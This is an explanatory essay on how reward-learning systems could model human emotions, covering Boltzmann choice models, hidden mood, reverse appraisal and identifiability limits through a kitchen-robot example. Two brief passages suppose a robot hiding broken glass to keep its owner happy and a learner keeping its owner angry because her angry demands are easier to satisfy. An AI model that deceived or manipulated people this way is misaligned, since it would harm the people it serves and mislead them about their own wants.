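# Inferring Human Emotions to Learn What People Want

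## Why feelings matter when machines learn from people

Some machine learning systems learn what to do by watching people or asking them questions, which researchers call reward learning. The system uses a person's behaviour to estimate a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Feelings can distort this behaviour, because moods affect how people act and answer. They can also show what people care about, as when someone frowns, laughs or swears at what the system does.

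A home robot clearing up after dinner can put everything in the dishwasher in ten minutes, at some risk to the good glasses, or spend forty minutes and wash the glasses by hand. It asks its owner which she would like. She has just quarreled with her brother on the phone, and she snaps at the robot to do the quick one. The robot now has one answer to learn from. She may value speed, she may have been angry and would have asked for the careful job on any other evening, or she may like things done fast and have been angry as well.

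Such cases are common in everyday life. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, mentions people who want healthy food when relaxed and greasy food when stressed, and an anxious driver who takes the faster route to a first date instead of a calmer one. Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead. He asks whether this shows a bias or that the person values living for the moment, and he thinks the question is hard, and in general perhaps impossible, to answer from behaviour.

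### Learning a reward function from choices

The simplest reward functions are weighted sums. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) expresses the reward of a whole course of action as ω · Φ, where Φ lists its features and ω lists the weight the person gives each one. In the dishes example, the features might be minutes taken, glasses broken and noise. The robot can measure the features but has to infer the weights.

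The robot can learn what its owner wants from demonstrations, which are records of a person doing the task. For example, the owner might steer the robot's arm through the washing-up. Estimating a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot can also learn from preference comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two behaviours. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of video-game clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and trained a neural network to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. Developers of large language models do much the same with pairs of written answers, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

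Comparisons and demonstrations both have weaknesses, even when feelings play no part. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison between two options carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration carries far more, but it may not match what the person wants. They cite a study by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one piece of mathematics covers both. A comparison is a choice from two options. A demonstration is a choice too, from all the things the person could have done instead. For either one, the usual choice model (the learner's assumption about how wants turn into choices) is

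P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(c))

where r(c) is the reward of option c and β is a number from zero upwards. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, and β the rationality coefficient. Better options are more likely, and β sets how much more likely. Suppose that the owner really prefers the careful job, by one unit of reward. With β at 0 she picks at random. With β at 1 she picks the careful job about 73 per cent of the time, with β at 5 more than 99 per cent, and as β grows without limit she never picks anything else.

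The robot uses Bayes' rule with this model to infer what she prefers from what she asks for. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at the start: the quick job is one unit better for her, or one unit worse. Each time she asks for the quick job, the odds that she prefers it rise by a factor of exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1. At that value of β, the probability that she prefers the quick job is 73 per cent after one snapped answer and 95 per cent after three.

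### Where the anger goes

The formula has no term for anger, so it treats anything that pulls a choice away from the best option, whether a slip of the finger or a fit of rage, as noise captured by β. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which still builds on the model, describes it as capturing an inability to optimise the true reward. Many systems do not fit β to the person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the common form of the model for comparisons sets β to 1. It also describes a variant in which the annotator follows the model 90 per cent of the time and answers at random the rest of the time.

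Random errors in the owner's choices average out. If she is merely careless, she will ask for the quick job on about 27 evenings in a hundred, and the robot will soon learn that she prefers the careful one. Anger pushes her choices in one direction, so its effect doesn't average out. Suppose the robot always asks at seven, her brother always calls at half past six, and the call leaves her so angry that she asks for the quick job on 80 evenings in a hundred. A robot that assumes β = 1 and fits the reward to these answers will conclude that the quick job is better for her by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units. She actually prefers the careful job, and more evenings only make the robot more confident in its mistake. Using a different β for all her answers doesn't help, because halving it, for example, doubles the estimated gap without changing its sign.

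*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that noisily rational models do not account for the systematic ways in which people depart from the best choice. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested how much this matters by simulating people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and having a learner treat their errors as random noise. The learner's estimates were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting guess. None of the simulated biases was an emotion, but psychologists report that emotions also affect choices systematically. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, concludes that the effects of emotion are "neither random nor epiphenomenal".

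*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives some support for using β. It found that a noisy model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the reward estimate, and that setting β too high does the most harm. A low β at least keeps the robot from drawing overconfident conclusions. β can also vary from answer to answer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the probability that an answer reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β for that answer accordingly. In their tests, where biased labels outnumbered sound ones by three to one, the resulting models preferred biased responses less often than models trained without the adjustment.

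Their work covers reasoning errors such as anchoring and does not test the method on emotion. Adding an anger detector to the same method would give the calm evenings more weight, which might well help the robot in the kitchen. But the method would also discard evidence. With β close to zero, the robot learns almost nothing from the answer she snapped, and it learns nothing from the fact that she snapped.

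Even a cleverer analysis of the choices alone could not tell a love of speed from anger. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that the same behaviour can come from many pairings of a reward function with a way of deciding. A calm person who loves speed and an angry person who loves her glasses give the same answer, and collecting more such answers won't distinguish them without some further assumption about how people decide. Human observers do make such assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) found that its subjects explained other people's choices by systematic deviations from the best one, and seemed to allow for these when they inferred preferences. Similarly, a housemate who had overheard the telephone call would be unlikely to conclude that the owner had stopped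 caring about her glasses.

### Some terms for feelings

Psychologists use "affect" to mean feelings of all kinds, including moods. They often describe it by its valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, from calm to activated. The owner in the kitchen is low in valence and high in arousal. A frightened person would be too, but fear and anger lead to different choices. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* summarises earlier experiments which found that fear makes people take fewer risks and anger makes them take more.

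An emotion label is a category, such as "angry" or "happy", that a person or program assigns to a face, voice, text or body signal. The label is a guess about what someone feels, and it can be wrong for reasons covered in a later section.

Appraisal theories, an influential account of emotion, hold that emotions arise from a person's evaluation of an event against their wants and beliefs. In the scheme that Lerner and colleagues use, anger goes with the sense that someone else caused and controlled the bad event, while fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control. This matters for reward learning because an evaluation against a person's wants contains information about those wants.

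The last distinction is where the feeling comes from. Integral emotion is caused by the options themselves, and incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated. The owner's anger at her brother is incidental to the dishes. If the robot had chipped two glasses the night before, her anger at it would be integral. She might express both in the same words and tone, and she might well feel both at once. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* describes a patient who is afraid because of the diagnosis and still angry after an argument with a spouse. That anger can affect decisions about treatment. Asking people where a feeling comes from may not help much, because incidental emotion typically carries over without awareness, according to Lerner and colleagues. Pham notes in *Emotion and Rationality* that people often misattribute their emotional state to whatever is in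 front of them.

The robot can't simply discard incidental feelings and trust integral ones, because integral feelings can also lead to worse choices. Lerner and colleagues call integral feelings a defensible input to a decision, and they cite patients whose brain injuries have dulled their emotions and who keep choosing risky gambles to the point of bankruptcy, though they understand that the gambles are bad. But they also give the example of someone whose fear of flying, which is integral to the choice of how to travel, leads them to drive instead, although driving the same distance is more likely to kill them.

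### Correcting for a feeling, learning from it, serving it

So how a learner should treat a feeling depends less on the feeling's source than on where it enters the learner's calculation. It can enter in three places.

When a feeling distorts a choice, it belongs in the choice model, because it changes the probability of an answer but not the reward. The system should correct for the feeling by inferring what reward would explain this answer from a person in this state, as the models in the next section do. Lerner and colleagues review a group of experiments in which sad participants typically accepted between 13 and 34 per cent less money than participants in a neutral mood to get it immediately instead of in three months. An assistant that ignored the sadness would infer that the person was impatient, and would keep offering small immediate payments after the sadness had passed.

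A learner can correct for a distorted choice and still learn from it. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner watched drivers merge into traffic and had to work out which of four reward functions each one had. Far-sighted drivers merged in the same way whatever their reward, so the learner could infer almost nothing from their choices. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed swung off the road to overtake, which revealed that they valued speed. The learner knew exactly how short-sighted the drivers were, and no real robot knows its owner's temper that well. Still, the result suggests that an answer given in anger could tell a robot more about what a person wants than a calm one, if the robot understands how anger affects that person's choices.

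A feeling can also be evidence of what the person wants, in which case the learner should treat it as an observation in addition to the choice. Jeon and colleagues come close to this with their example of someone who switches a robot off "in a state of panic". On their account, the robot should conclude that its next action would have been disastrous by that person's standards. In their formalism, however, the robot infers this only from the choice to switch it off. Someone who switched it off out of boredom would have made the same choice from the same two options, and for a given β the robot would draw the same conclusion. The formalism therefore leaves out much of what an onlooker could learn from the panic.

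People also want to have or avoid some feelings for their own sake. These feelings belong in the reward function, as features with their own weights. *How much Fear?*, a study of attitudes to wildlife conservation, describes the standard view that people may choose the outcome they expect to feel best about. Lerner and colleagues include these expected feelings in their model of decision making as part of what an outcome is worth. If the owner wants a peaceful evening, the robot should help her have one. It might do the careful job quietly, or leave it until she has gone to bed. Philosophers disagree about whether feelings are part of what people value or only a sign of it, and a later section discusses this.

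A single feeling can distort a person's choices, reveal what she wants, and matter in itself. Suppose the robot has woken the baby by dropping a pan, and the owner is furious. Her fury makes her demand the quick job, which she will regret when she sees the broken glasses. It also shows that she minds noise near the nursery, far more clearly than a month of dishwashing choices would. And being furious is bad in itself, so she would have given something up to avoid it. A robot that only corrects for her anger won't learn that she minds the noise. One that only learns from her anger will treat her anger at her brother's phone calls as a reaction to its own behavior. One that only tries to improve her mood may find that hiding the broken glass is the surest way to keep her happy.

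### What would count as an improvement

None of this shows that a learner with a model of emotion would do better in practice. It might recognise anger perfectly and gain nothing, because it draws the wrong conclusion from the anger or because the person's choices already provided enough information. Testing this requires running the same learner on the same choices with and without the emotion model. The model helps if it brings the learner's estimate closer to the person's real reward function or leads the learner to serve the person better.

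Chan and colleagues score the learner's estimate with log loss, a penalty that falls as the learner puts more probability on the true reward function. With four candidates, an even guess scores about 1.39. Their learner scored 1.38 on the far-sighted drivers and 0.69 on the most short-sighted ones. They also had a simulated car act on the inferred reward and measured how well it did by the true one. Either measure can improve without the other. A better estimate may not change what the robot does, and a robot that backs away from raised voices may behave better without a better estimate of what its owner wants.

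Both measures need a true reward to check against, which is why so much of this research uses simulated people or games. Ibarz and colleagues could check their learned rewards against the score built into each Atari game, but nobody can look up such a score for the robot's owner. Experimenters can pay volunteers to pursue a goal that the learner does not know. They can also test how well the learner predicts what the same people choose once they have calmed down, though this assumes that the calm choice reflects what they really want.

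An emotion model should also be compared with a strong baseline. Beating a learner that fixes β at 1 is weak evidence, because fitting β to the person can already improve on a fixed value. The emotion model should beat a learner with a fitted β, and preferably one that also lowers β for suspect answers, as Horter and colleagues do. If the emotion model uses a camera or microphone, the baseline should get the same recordings. Otherwise, a gain may come from the extra data rather than from modeling emotion.

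## Formal models of choice with a hidden emotional state

A learner that corrects for a feeling needs a formula for how the feeling affects choices, while one that learns from a feeling needs a formula for how events affect the feeling. One model can use both formulas, because the anger that follows one event can influence the next choice.

### Emotion as a cause of choices

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys economic models in which a person always picks the best option given everything she observes. Her choices look random to an outsider because he observes only part of this, and the part hidden from him could include her feelings. If the hidden part adds a random amount to the value of each option, and these amounts have an extreme value distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

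Anger is a hidden influence too, but it doesn't behave like these random amounts. They favour no option and usually have no memory, while anger can last all evening and push towards the quick job every time. It therefore needs its own term. Let R(c) be the reward of option c, let e be the person's emotional state, and let a(c, e) be the push that this state gives to option c. The choice model becomes

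P(c | R, e) ∝ exp(β · [R(c) + a(c, e)])

An angry owner may demand the quick job as though it were worth R(c) + 1 to her, but it is worth only R(c) once the dishes are done.

The robot usually doesn't know e. It has to consider each state she might be in, work out how likely her request would be in that state, and weight the results by how likely the states are:

P(R | c) ∝ P(R) · Σₑ P(c | R, e) P(e | R)

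The last factor, P(e | R), depends on where the feeling comes from. A quarrel with her brother has nothing to do with the dishes, so for incidental anger P(e | R) = P(e). Integral anger can depend on R, because an owner who values speed is more likely to lose her temper with a slow robot. Her anger would then be evidence about R even before she asked for anything.

Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either she values speed, and the quick job is worth 1 to her and the careful job 0, or she values safety, and these numbers are reversed. β is 2, and anger adds 1 to the quick job. She asks for the quick job.

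If the robot knows that the owner is calm, it can infer from her request for the quick job that she values speed with probability 0.88, because an owner who values speed would ask for that job 88 per cent of the time and one who values safety 12 per cent of the time. If the robot knows that she is angry, an owner who values speed would ask for the quick job 98 per cent of the time. For an owner who values safety, anger's push towards the quick job exactly cancels her preference, so she would ask for it 50 per cent of the time. The probability that she values speed is then 0.98/(0.98 + 0.50), or 0.66.

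More often, the robot will have only a guess about her mood. If it thinks she is angry with probability 0.7, hearing her request raises that probability to 0.78, because angry people ask for the quick job more often. The formula uses the updated probability to weight 0.66 and 0.88, which gives 0.71. The original probability would have given 0.73.

An angry request for the careful job would have been stronger evidence that she values safety than a calm one, because she would have made it despite the push from her anger. The robot would have been 97 per cent sure after an angry request and 88 per cent sure after a calm one.

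### When the robot misreads her mood

Suppose the owner is calm but the robot thinks she is angry, perhaps because she frowns when she is tired. After she asks once for the quick job, the robot puts the probability that she values speed at 0.66, when it should be 0.88. The error is worse when she asks for the careful job, because the robot believes she has overcome her anger to ask for it and gives the request far too much weight.

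A calm owner who values speed asks for the quick job on 88% of evenings. The robot treats those requests as only weak evidence that she values speed, and treats her choice on each of the other evenings as strong evidence that she values safety. It still eventually concludes that she values speed, but on average it gains evidence nearly eight times more slowly than a robot that knows she is calm. If her choices are slightly noisier than the robot assumes, it may never reach that conclusion. With a true β of 1.5 instead of 2, she asks for the quick job on 82% of evenings, and the robot becomes increasingly certain that she values safety.

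Correcting for anger the owner doesn't feel can do as much damage as ignoring real anger. If a robot mistakes an angry owner who values safety for a calm one, it would see her ask for each job half the time and would never settle on whether she values safety or speed. If her anger pushed her more strongly toward speed, the robot would conclude that she values speed.

### Other places where a feeling could enter

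Anger may not act as a fixed push toward one option, though that is the simplest way to model it. Chan and colleagues simulated biases by changing one term at a time in the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation as the reward now plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. An emotion could change the same terms, by making choices noisier, reducing the weight given to the future, or altering how likely good outcomes seem. Their formula for optimism multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω · value), where ω is the strength of the bias, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

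If anger makes the owner optimistic, she asks for the quick job because she thinks the glasses will survive. If anger instead pushes her directly towards the quick job, her request looks the same until the robot tells her that a glass will certainly break. An optimistic owner would then change her mind, but one pushed directly towards the quick job might not. A robot with the wrong model of anger could fit her choices on every evening so far and still mispredict the next one.

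Anger might also stop her from thinking of some options at all. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational choice, the learner must assume which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. Its example is a shopper who buys the package with the flashy design because she effectively couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared both will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's feedback for the worst she could have given and updates strongly towards the opposite of her true reward. Some errors about the set of options do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure could err in the safer direction.

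A furious owner may consider only two options, washing the dishes quickly or washing them carefully, even though she would have been happiest leaving them until morning. If the robot assumes she considered all three, it will conclude that she dislikes waiting.

In *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022) model how emotions affect a person's goals. In their model, beliefs, goals and emotions can change within seconds or minutes, while general preferences change over months or years. An emotion can produce a goal that contradicts the person's general preferences, and it can strengthen biases in their beliefs. They fitted the model to 15 people and report that it precisely predicted their states of mind and behaviour. The model mainly treats general preferences as fixed parameters, so this result doesn't show that modelling emotion helps a learner discover those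 preferences. But the difference in speed is useful, because if general preferences change slowly, whatever changes between a calm evening and an angry one is probably not a general preference.

### Emotion as an effect: reverse appraisal

So far the robot has used the owner's mood only to interpret her request, but it can also watch how she reacts to the result. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes how ordinary people reason about each other's emotions. An outcome, together with a person's beliefs and desires, produces an emotion, and the emotion produces an expression and perhaps an action. An observer who knows this can reason backwards from the emotion to the beliefs and desires. This is called reverse appraisal, a term the paper takes from de Melo and others.

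The derivation takes only Bayes' rule. Let b be the person's beliefs, d her desires, e her emotion and o the outcome. Then

P(b, d | e, o) = P(e | b, d, o) · P(b, d | o) / P(e | o)

The denominator is the same for every combination of beliefs and desires, so the robot can drop it and rescale at the end. If the outcome alone carries no information about what she believed or wanted, P(b, d | o) is just P(b, d), and the formula becomes

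P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) · P(b, d)

The factor P(e | b, d, o) models appraisal as the probability that someone with beliefs b and desires d would feel emotion e about outcome o.

Dropping o from the last factor is reasonable for an outcome like the weather, but wrong when the person helped cause the outcome, as the owner did when she asked for the quick job. The robot should then start from what it has already learned from her request. In the example, if she was angry when she asked, it starts from 0.66.

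The robot can't see an emotion either, only an expression x, such as a smile. It therefore has to sum over the emotions that she might be feeling:

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) · Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b, d, o)

This assumes that what she wants affects her face only through what she feels. The assumption fails if she smiles politely because she wants the robot to go away.

Suppose the robot finishes the quick job and shows her the result. The probability that she is pleased is 0.8 if the outcome is what she wanted and 0.2 if it isn't. She smiles 70 per cent of the time when pleased and 20 per cent of the time when not. The probability of a smile is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 if she got what she wanted, and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 if she didn't. A smile is twice as likely if she values speed, so seeing one raises the robot's probability that she does from 0.66 to 0.80. A blank face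 instead lowers it to 0.53.

If the robot knew for certain that she was pleased, the probability would rise to 0.89. Even perfect emotion recognition could not raise it further, because her feelings are an imperfect guide to her wants. If she were equally likely to be pleased whether or not she got what she wanted, the robot could recognise her pleasure perfectly and still learn nothing about her wants. Ong and colleagues note that some earlier models assumed perfect recognition and left out the sum. In this example, that assumption would make the robot overconfident whenever she smiled.

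Reverse appraisal infers beliefs as well as desires, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a glass breaks and the owner looks both upset and surprised. Her surprise suggests that she didn't know about the risk. Her request for the quick job is then weak evidence of how she weighs speed against glasses, since she didn't think she was choosing between them. If she looks upset but unsurprised, she probably knew the risk and took it. A robot that only classified her expression as pleasant or unpleasant couldn't tell these cases apart.

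The expression also has to be about the outcome. The robot can't learn how someone feels about the dishes from her laugh at a joke on the radio. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* that most models store an emotion as a number or a short list of numbers, which leaves out what the person is angry at and how long it will last. They propose writing emotion models as programs that can represent such relations. For the robot, "angry at her brother" and "angry at me" should be different values of e. The robot should correct for either kind of anger when it interprets her request, but anger at the robot is probably also a reaction to something it did, so the robot should also use it as evidence about what she wants.

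Reverse appraisal and reward-rational choice both use Bayes' rule to infer what a person wants, but they interpret a smile differently. Under reward-rational choice, a robot could treat the smile as a choice between smiling and frowning, and infer which wants would make smiling the better option. But people mostly don't smile to get something. With an appraisal model, the robot instead infers which wants would have made the outcome pleasant. The model must also account for what the person expected, since someone who expects a disaster may smile at a mediocre result. Ong and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged a gambler's feelings partly by how much she won compared with the gamble's average payoff.

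### What angry choices cannot reveal

The worked example assumed that the robot knew how much anger adds to the value of the quick job, which it would rarely know. Suppose instead that it sees the owner only when she is angry, and that it considers two explanations for her requests. Either she values speed and anger adds nothing, or she values safety and anger adds 2 to the value of the quick job. The quick job leads by 1 in both cases (1 − 0 in the first and 2 − 1 in the second), so she would ask for it 88 per cent of the time under either explanation. After a thousand angry evenings, the robot can predict her requests very well, but the relative probability of the two explanations is the same as it was at the start.

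Let Δ be the amount by which she prefers the quick job, negative if she prefers the careful one, and let a be the amount that anger adds to Δ. The log-odds that she asks for the quick job are β(Δ + a) when she is angry and βΔ when she is calm. We can infer only the total, Δ + a, from angry evenings, but a few calm evenings would be enough to tell the two explanations apart. When calm, an owner who values speed asks for the quick job 88 per cent of the time, and one who values safety does so 12 per cent of the time. Each calm request for the quick job therefore multiplies the odds that she values speed rather than safety by about 7.4.

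By watching an owner on calm evenings, the robot can't separate β, the consistency of her choices, from the size of her preference. This matters little if it only has to pick between the two jobs. The problem is more serious if anger can also change β. Suppose she asks for the quick job 88 per cent of the time when calm and 98 per cent when angry. Anger may have added 1 to the value she places on the quick job, or it may have doubled β from 2 to 4 and made her more consistent. To tell which, the robot needs a task in which she prefers the slower option when calm. When angry, she will choose that option more often if anger makes her more consistent, and less often if it pushes her towards speed.

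Her reactions can help even if the robot never sees her calm. Suppose it does the quick job on ten angry evenings and she smiles at the result on six of them. With the smile rates above, this is nearly seven times more likely if she values speed, and the robot can be 87 per cent sure that she does. It could never have learned this from her requests. But this inference works only if the smile rates hold when she is angry, and anger may well suppress smiles or make some of them sarcastic.

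Recent theory describes the limits for longer sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem, which goes back to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, on learners that know the choice model, the discount rate and how actions lead to outcomes. Even with unlimited data, such a learner can identify the reward r(s, a) of taking action a in situation s only up to a change of the form

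r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ is any bounded function of the situation, γ is the discount rate and s′ is the situation that follows. It is like a deposit that the person pays on the way into a situation and gets back, with interest, at her next action. Her choices stay the same, so no record of them can reveal it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general sets of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour also leaves open the reward of anything the person would never do.

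These changes don't affect which behaviour is best in the environment where the learner observed the person. Hidden anger is more dangerous because it can reverse the learner's conclusion. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out part of the person's situation, the learned reward can absorb her beliefs and constraints. A reward learned without a term for anger would absorb anger's effect on her choices in the same way.

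*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a check for this kind of omission. It adds a hidden factor z to the reward and to the person's behaviour, and uses the size of z to judge how much might be missing from the record. A small z supports more confidence in using the data for other purposes. The size is meaningful only if the designer restricts how z enters the reward, because otherwise the learner can shrink z and enlarge its effect to match. The same difficulty arises with anger, since mild anger with a strong effect looks the same as strong anger with a mild effect. The robot could use the check to detect that it had missed something, but not to identify the quarrel or determine whether it changed what she wanted.

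### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The robot in the example had only two explanations to choose from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if a learner has no idea how a person makes decisions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They give the learner a great advantage by assuming it knows the policy perfectly. For the robot, this would mean knowing what its owner would ask for on every possible evening, in every mood.

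Even so, every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever the learner does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

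A planner that ignores the reward function is a strange way to explain a person, and the obvious reply is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Three odd explanations need hardly anything more:

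- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, so she wants the quick job whenever she asks for it.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

A sensible explanation, for example that she cares about her glasses but anger makes her hasty, has to specify how hasty, at what level of anger, and for which kinds of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. They mention that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details. They conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are always longer.

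Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about opposites is stronger. For any explanation, reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversal takes only a few extra lines of code, so simplicity can't distinguish an owner who wants to keep her glasses from one who wants them broken and consistently acts against that wish. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

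The theorem still applies when the robot can observe expressions. If the robot records smiles as part of the owner's behaviour, they also have a reversed explanation, in which she smiles when she doesn't get what she wants. Under that explanation, the smile at the quick job would have lowered the robot's estimate from 0.66 to 0.50. Reverse appraisal works because the robot assumes that people tend to smile when they get what they want. This assumption is very plausible, but the robot can't infer it from the data alone.

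### Assumptions and data that would help

No practical system considers every possible planner. Using the Boltzmann model with a positive β means assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which already rules out the owner who wants her glasses broken. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they are about what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and often agree.

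Moods make it much harder to dismiss one of the odd explanations, that the owner really does want speed when she is angry and safety when she is calm. In an appendix on manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a person with a switch. She acts on her ordinary wants when the switch is off, and as though she wanted something else when it is on. One explanation is that she is rational throughout and wants different things in the two states. Another is that she wants the same things throughout, but the switch overrides her usual behaviour when it is on. Both explanations predict exactly what she does in both states.

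If anger switches her preference, the robot can learn what she asks for in each mood and still not know whether to do what she asks when she is angry. Calm choices helped earlier because both hypotheses assumed that her preference stayed the same and only the push varied. Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism has no natural default state, so calm choices count for more only if someone decides that they should.

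Getting this right also matters because a learner may be able to influence the person. In the same appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner could gain, by its own estimate, from flipping the switch, even if it assigns a low probability to the altered wants being the real ones. It can choose altered wants that are very easy to satisfy, and the gain if they count may outweigh the small probability that they do. For example, a robot that treats its owner's angry demands as what she really wants, and finds them easier to satisfy than her calm ones, might do better by its own estimate if it kept her angry.

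The robot could ask its owner, once she has calmed down, which request she stands by. Her answer would be useful evidence, but she may be mistaken, for example in saying that she wasn't really angry. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating people's judgements of their own rationality as final, citing studies in which such judgements changed with the order of the questions and others in which people failed to notice their own biases.

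Another option is to look at how she reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may call to win his money, because her cards look better than his, or call to flatter him by losing, because his confident manner convinces her that his hand is better. We couldn't tell from her call alone which she wants, but we could from the steps of her reasoning. An expression is sometimes a clue to such steps. An owner who glances anxiously at the glasses before snapping "the quick one" has probably thought about them. The clue still needs interpreting, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that even a full view of Alice's reasoning would help only if its parts mean what they seem to mean.

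### How accurate the model has to be

Any emotion model will be partly wrong, so a designer needs to know how much error is tolerable. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The paper constructs biases to cause this. It also identifies conditions, which it describes as reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, making the model more accurate lowers the upper limit on the error in the reward.

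Strong emotions could bring a robot close to the bad case without anyone constructing it. Suppose fury adds 5 to the quick job. An owner who values speed would then ask for the careful job about 6 times in a million, and one who values safety about 335 times in a million. Both ask for the quick job almost every time, so the robot's conclusion depends almost entirely on the rare exceptions. If an owner who values speed misspeaks once in a thousand evenings, the model is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but after those evenings the robot would consider it about 39 times more likely that she values safety than speed. A designer could prevent this by including a small rate of random slips in the model, or by having the robot ignore requests made in a fury.

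*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and derives the exact conditions under which each is robust to its errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this work and shows exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of several popular models. It also provides tools for analysing new models this way, which a designer could apply to a model that includes emotion. It concludes that, outside very narrow domains, it is unrealistic to expect to remove all ambiguity and error.

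Chan and colleagues' simulation results are more encouraging for models that are roughly right. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed random noise. A learner that modeled short-sightedness in the wrong mathematical form also did better. Knowing that anger makes its owner hasty might be most of what the robot needs, even if it misjudges how hasty.

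The same simulations tested how much a perfect model of a bias could help a learner. In small artificial environments with 64 possible reward functions, every type of bias except one had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it could from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. The learner inferred the most from simulated optimists. Biased behaviour can reveal more partly because a perfectly rational person's choices show only which option she prefers. If they were perfectly rational, an owner who prefers the quick job by one unit and an owner who prefers it by three would both ask for it every time. With β at 1, they would ask for it 73 and 95 per cent of the time, and the robot could tell them apart.

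Knowing how angry someone is could similarly reveal how strong a preference is. An owner who still asks for the careful job when she is furious probably values safety more than one who stops asking for it at the first irritation. But Chan and colleagues caution that using a bias this way requires a precise model of it, while a rough model is enough to do better than treating the bias as noise. They also simulated only fixed biases.

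Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied a kind of change related to changes in mood. Their simulated people were still learning about their environment while the machine observed them. In a small grid world, the machine started by giving each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4 per cent. When it wrongly assumed that the person's behaviour followed a fixed pattern, it still gave the true reward function barely more than 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. When its model included the person's learning, but somewhat inaccurately, it usually did much better, reaching at least 20 per cent across a wide range of wrong settings for one type of person.

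Giles and Chan also describe a case in which a person's response to an outcome can reveal her preferences when her choices don't. She picks one of two buttons, and each gives her an apple or a banana at random. If she knows the outcome is random, her choices don't show which fruit she likes. If she is still learning how the buttons work, she will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit she likes and switch after getting the other. The robot could learn her preference from her face when the fruit appears, without waiting for her next choice.

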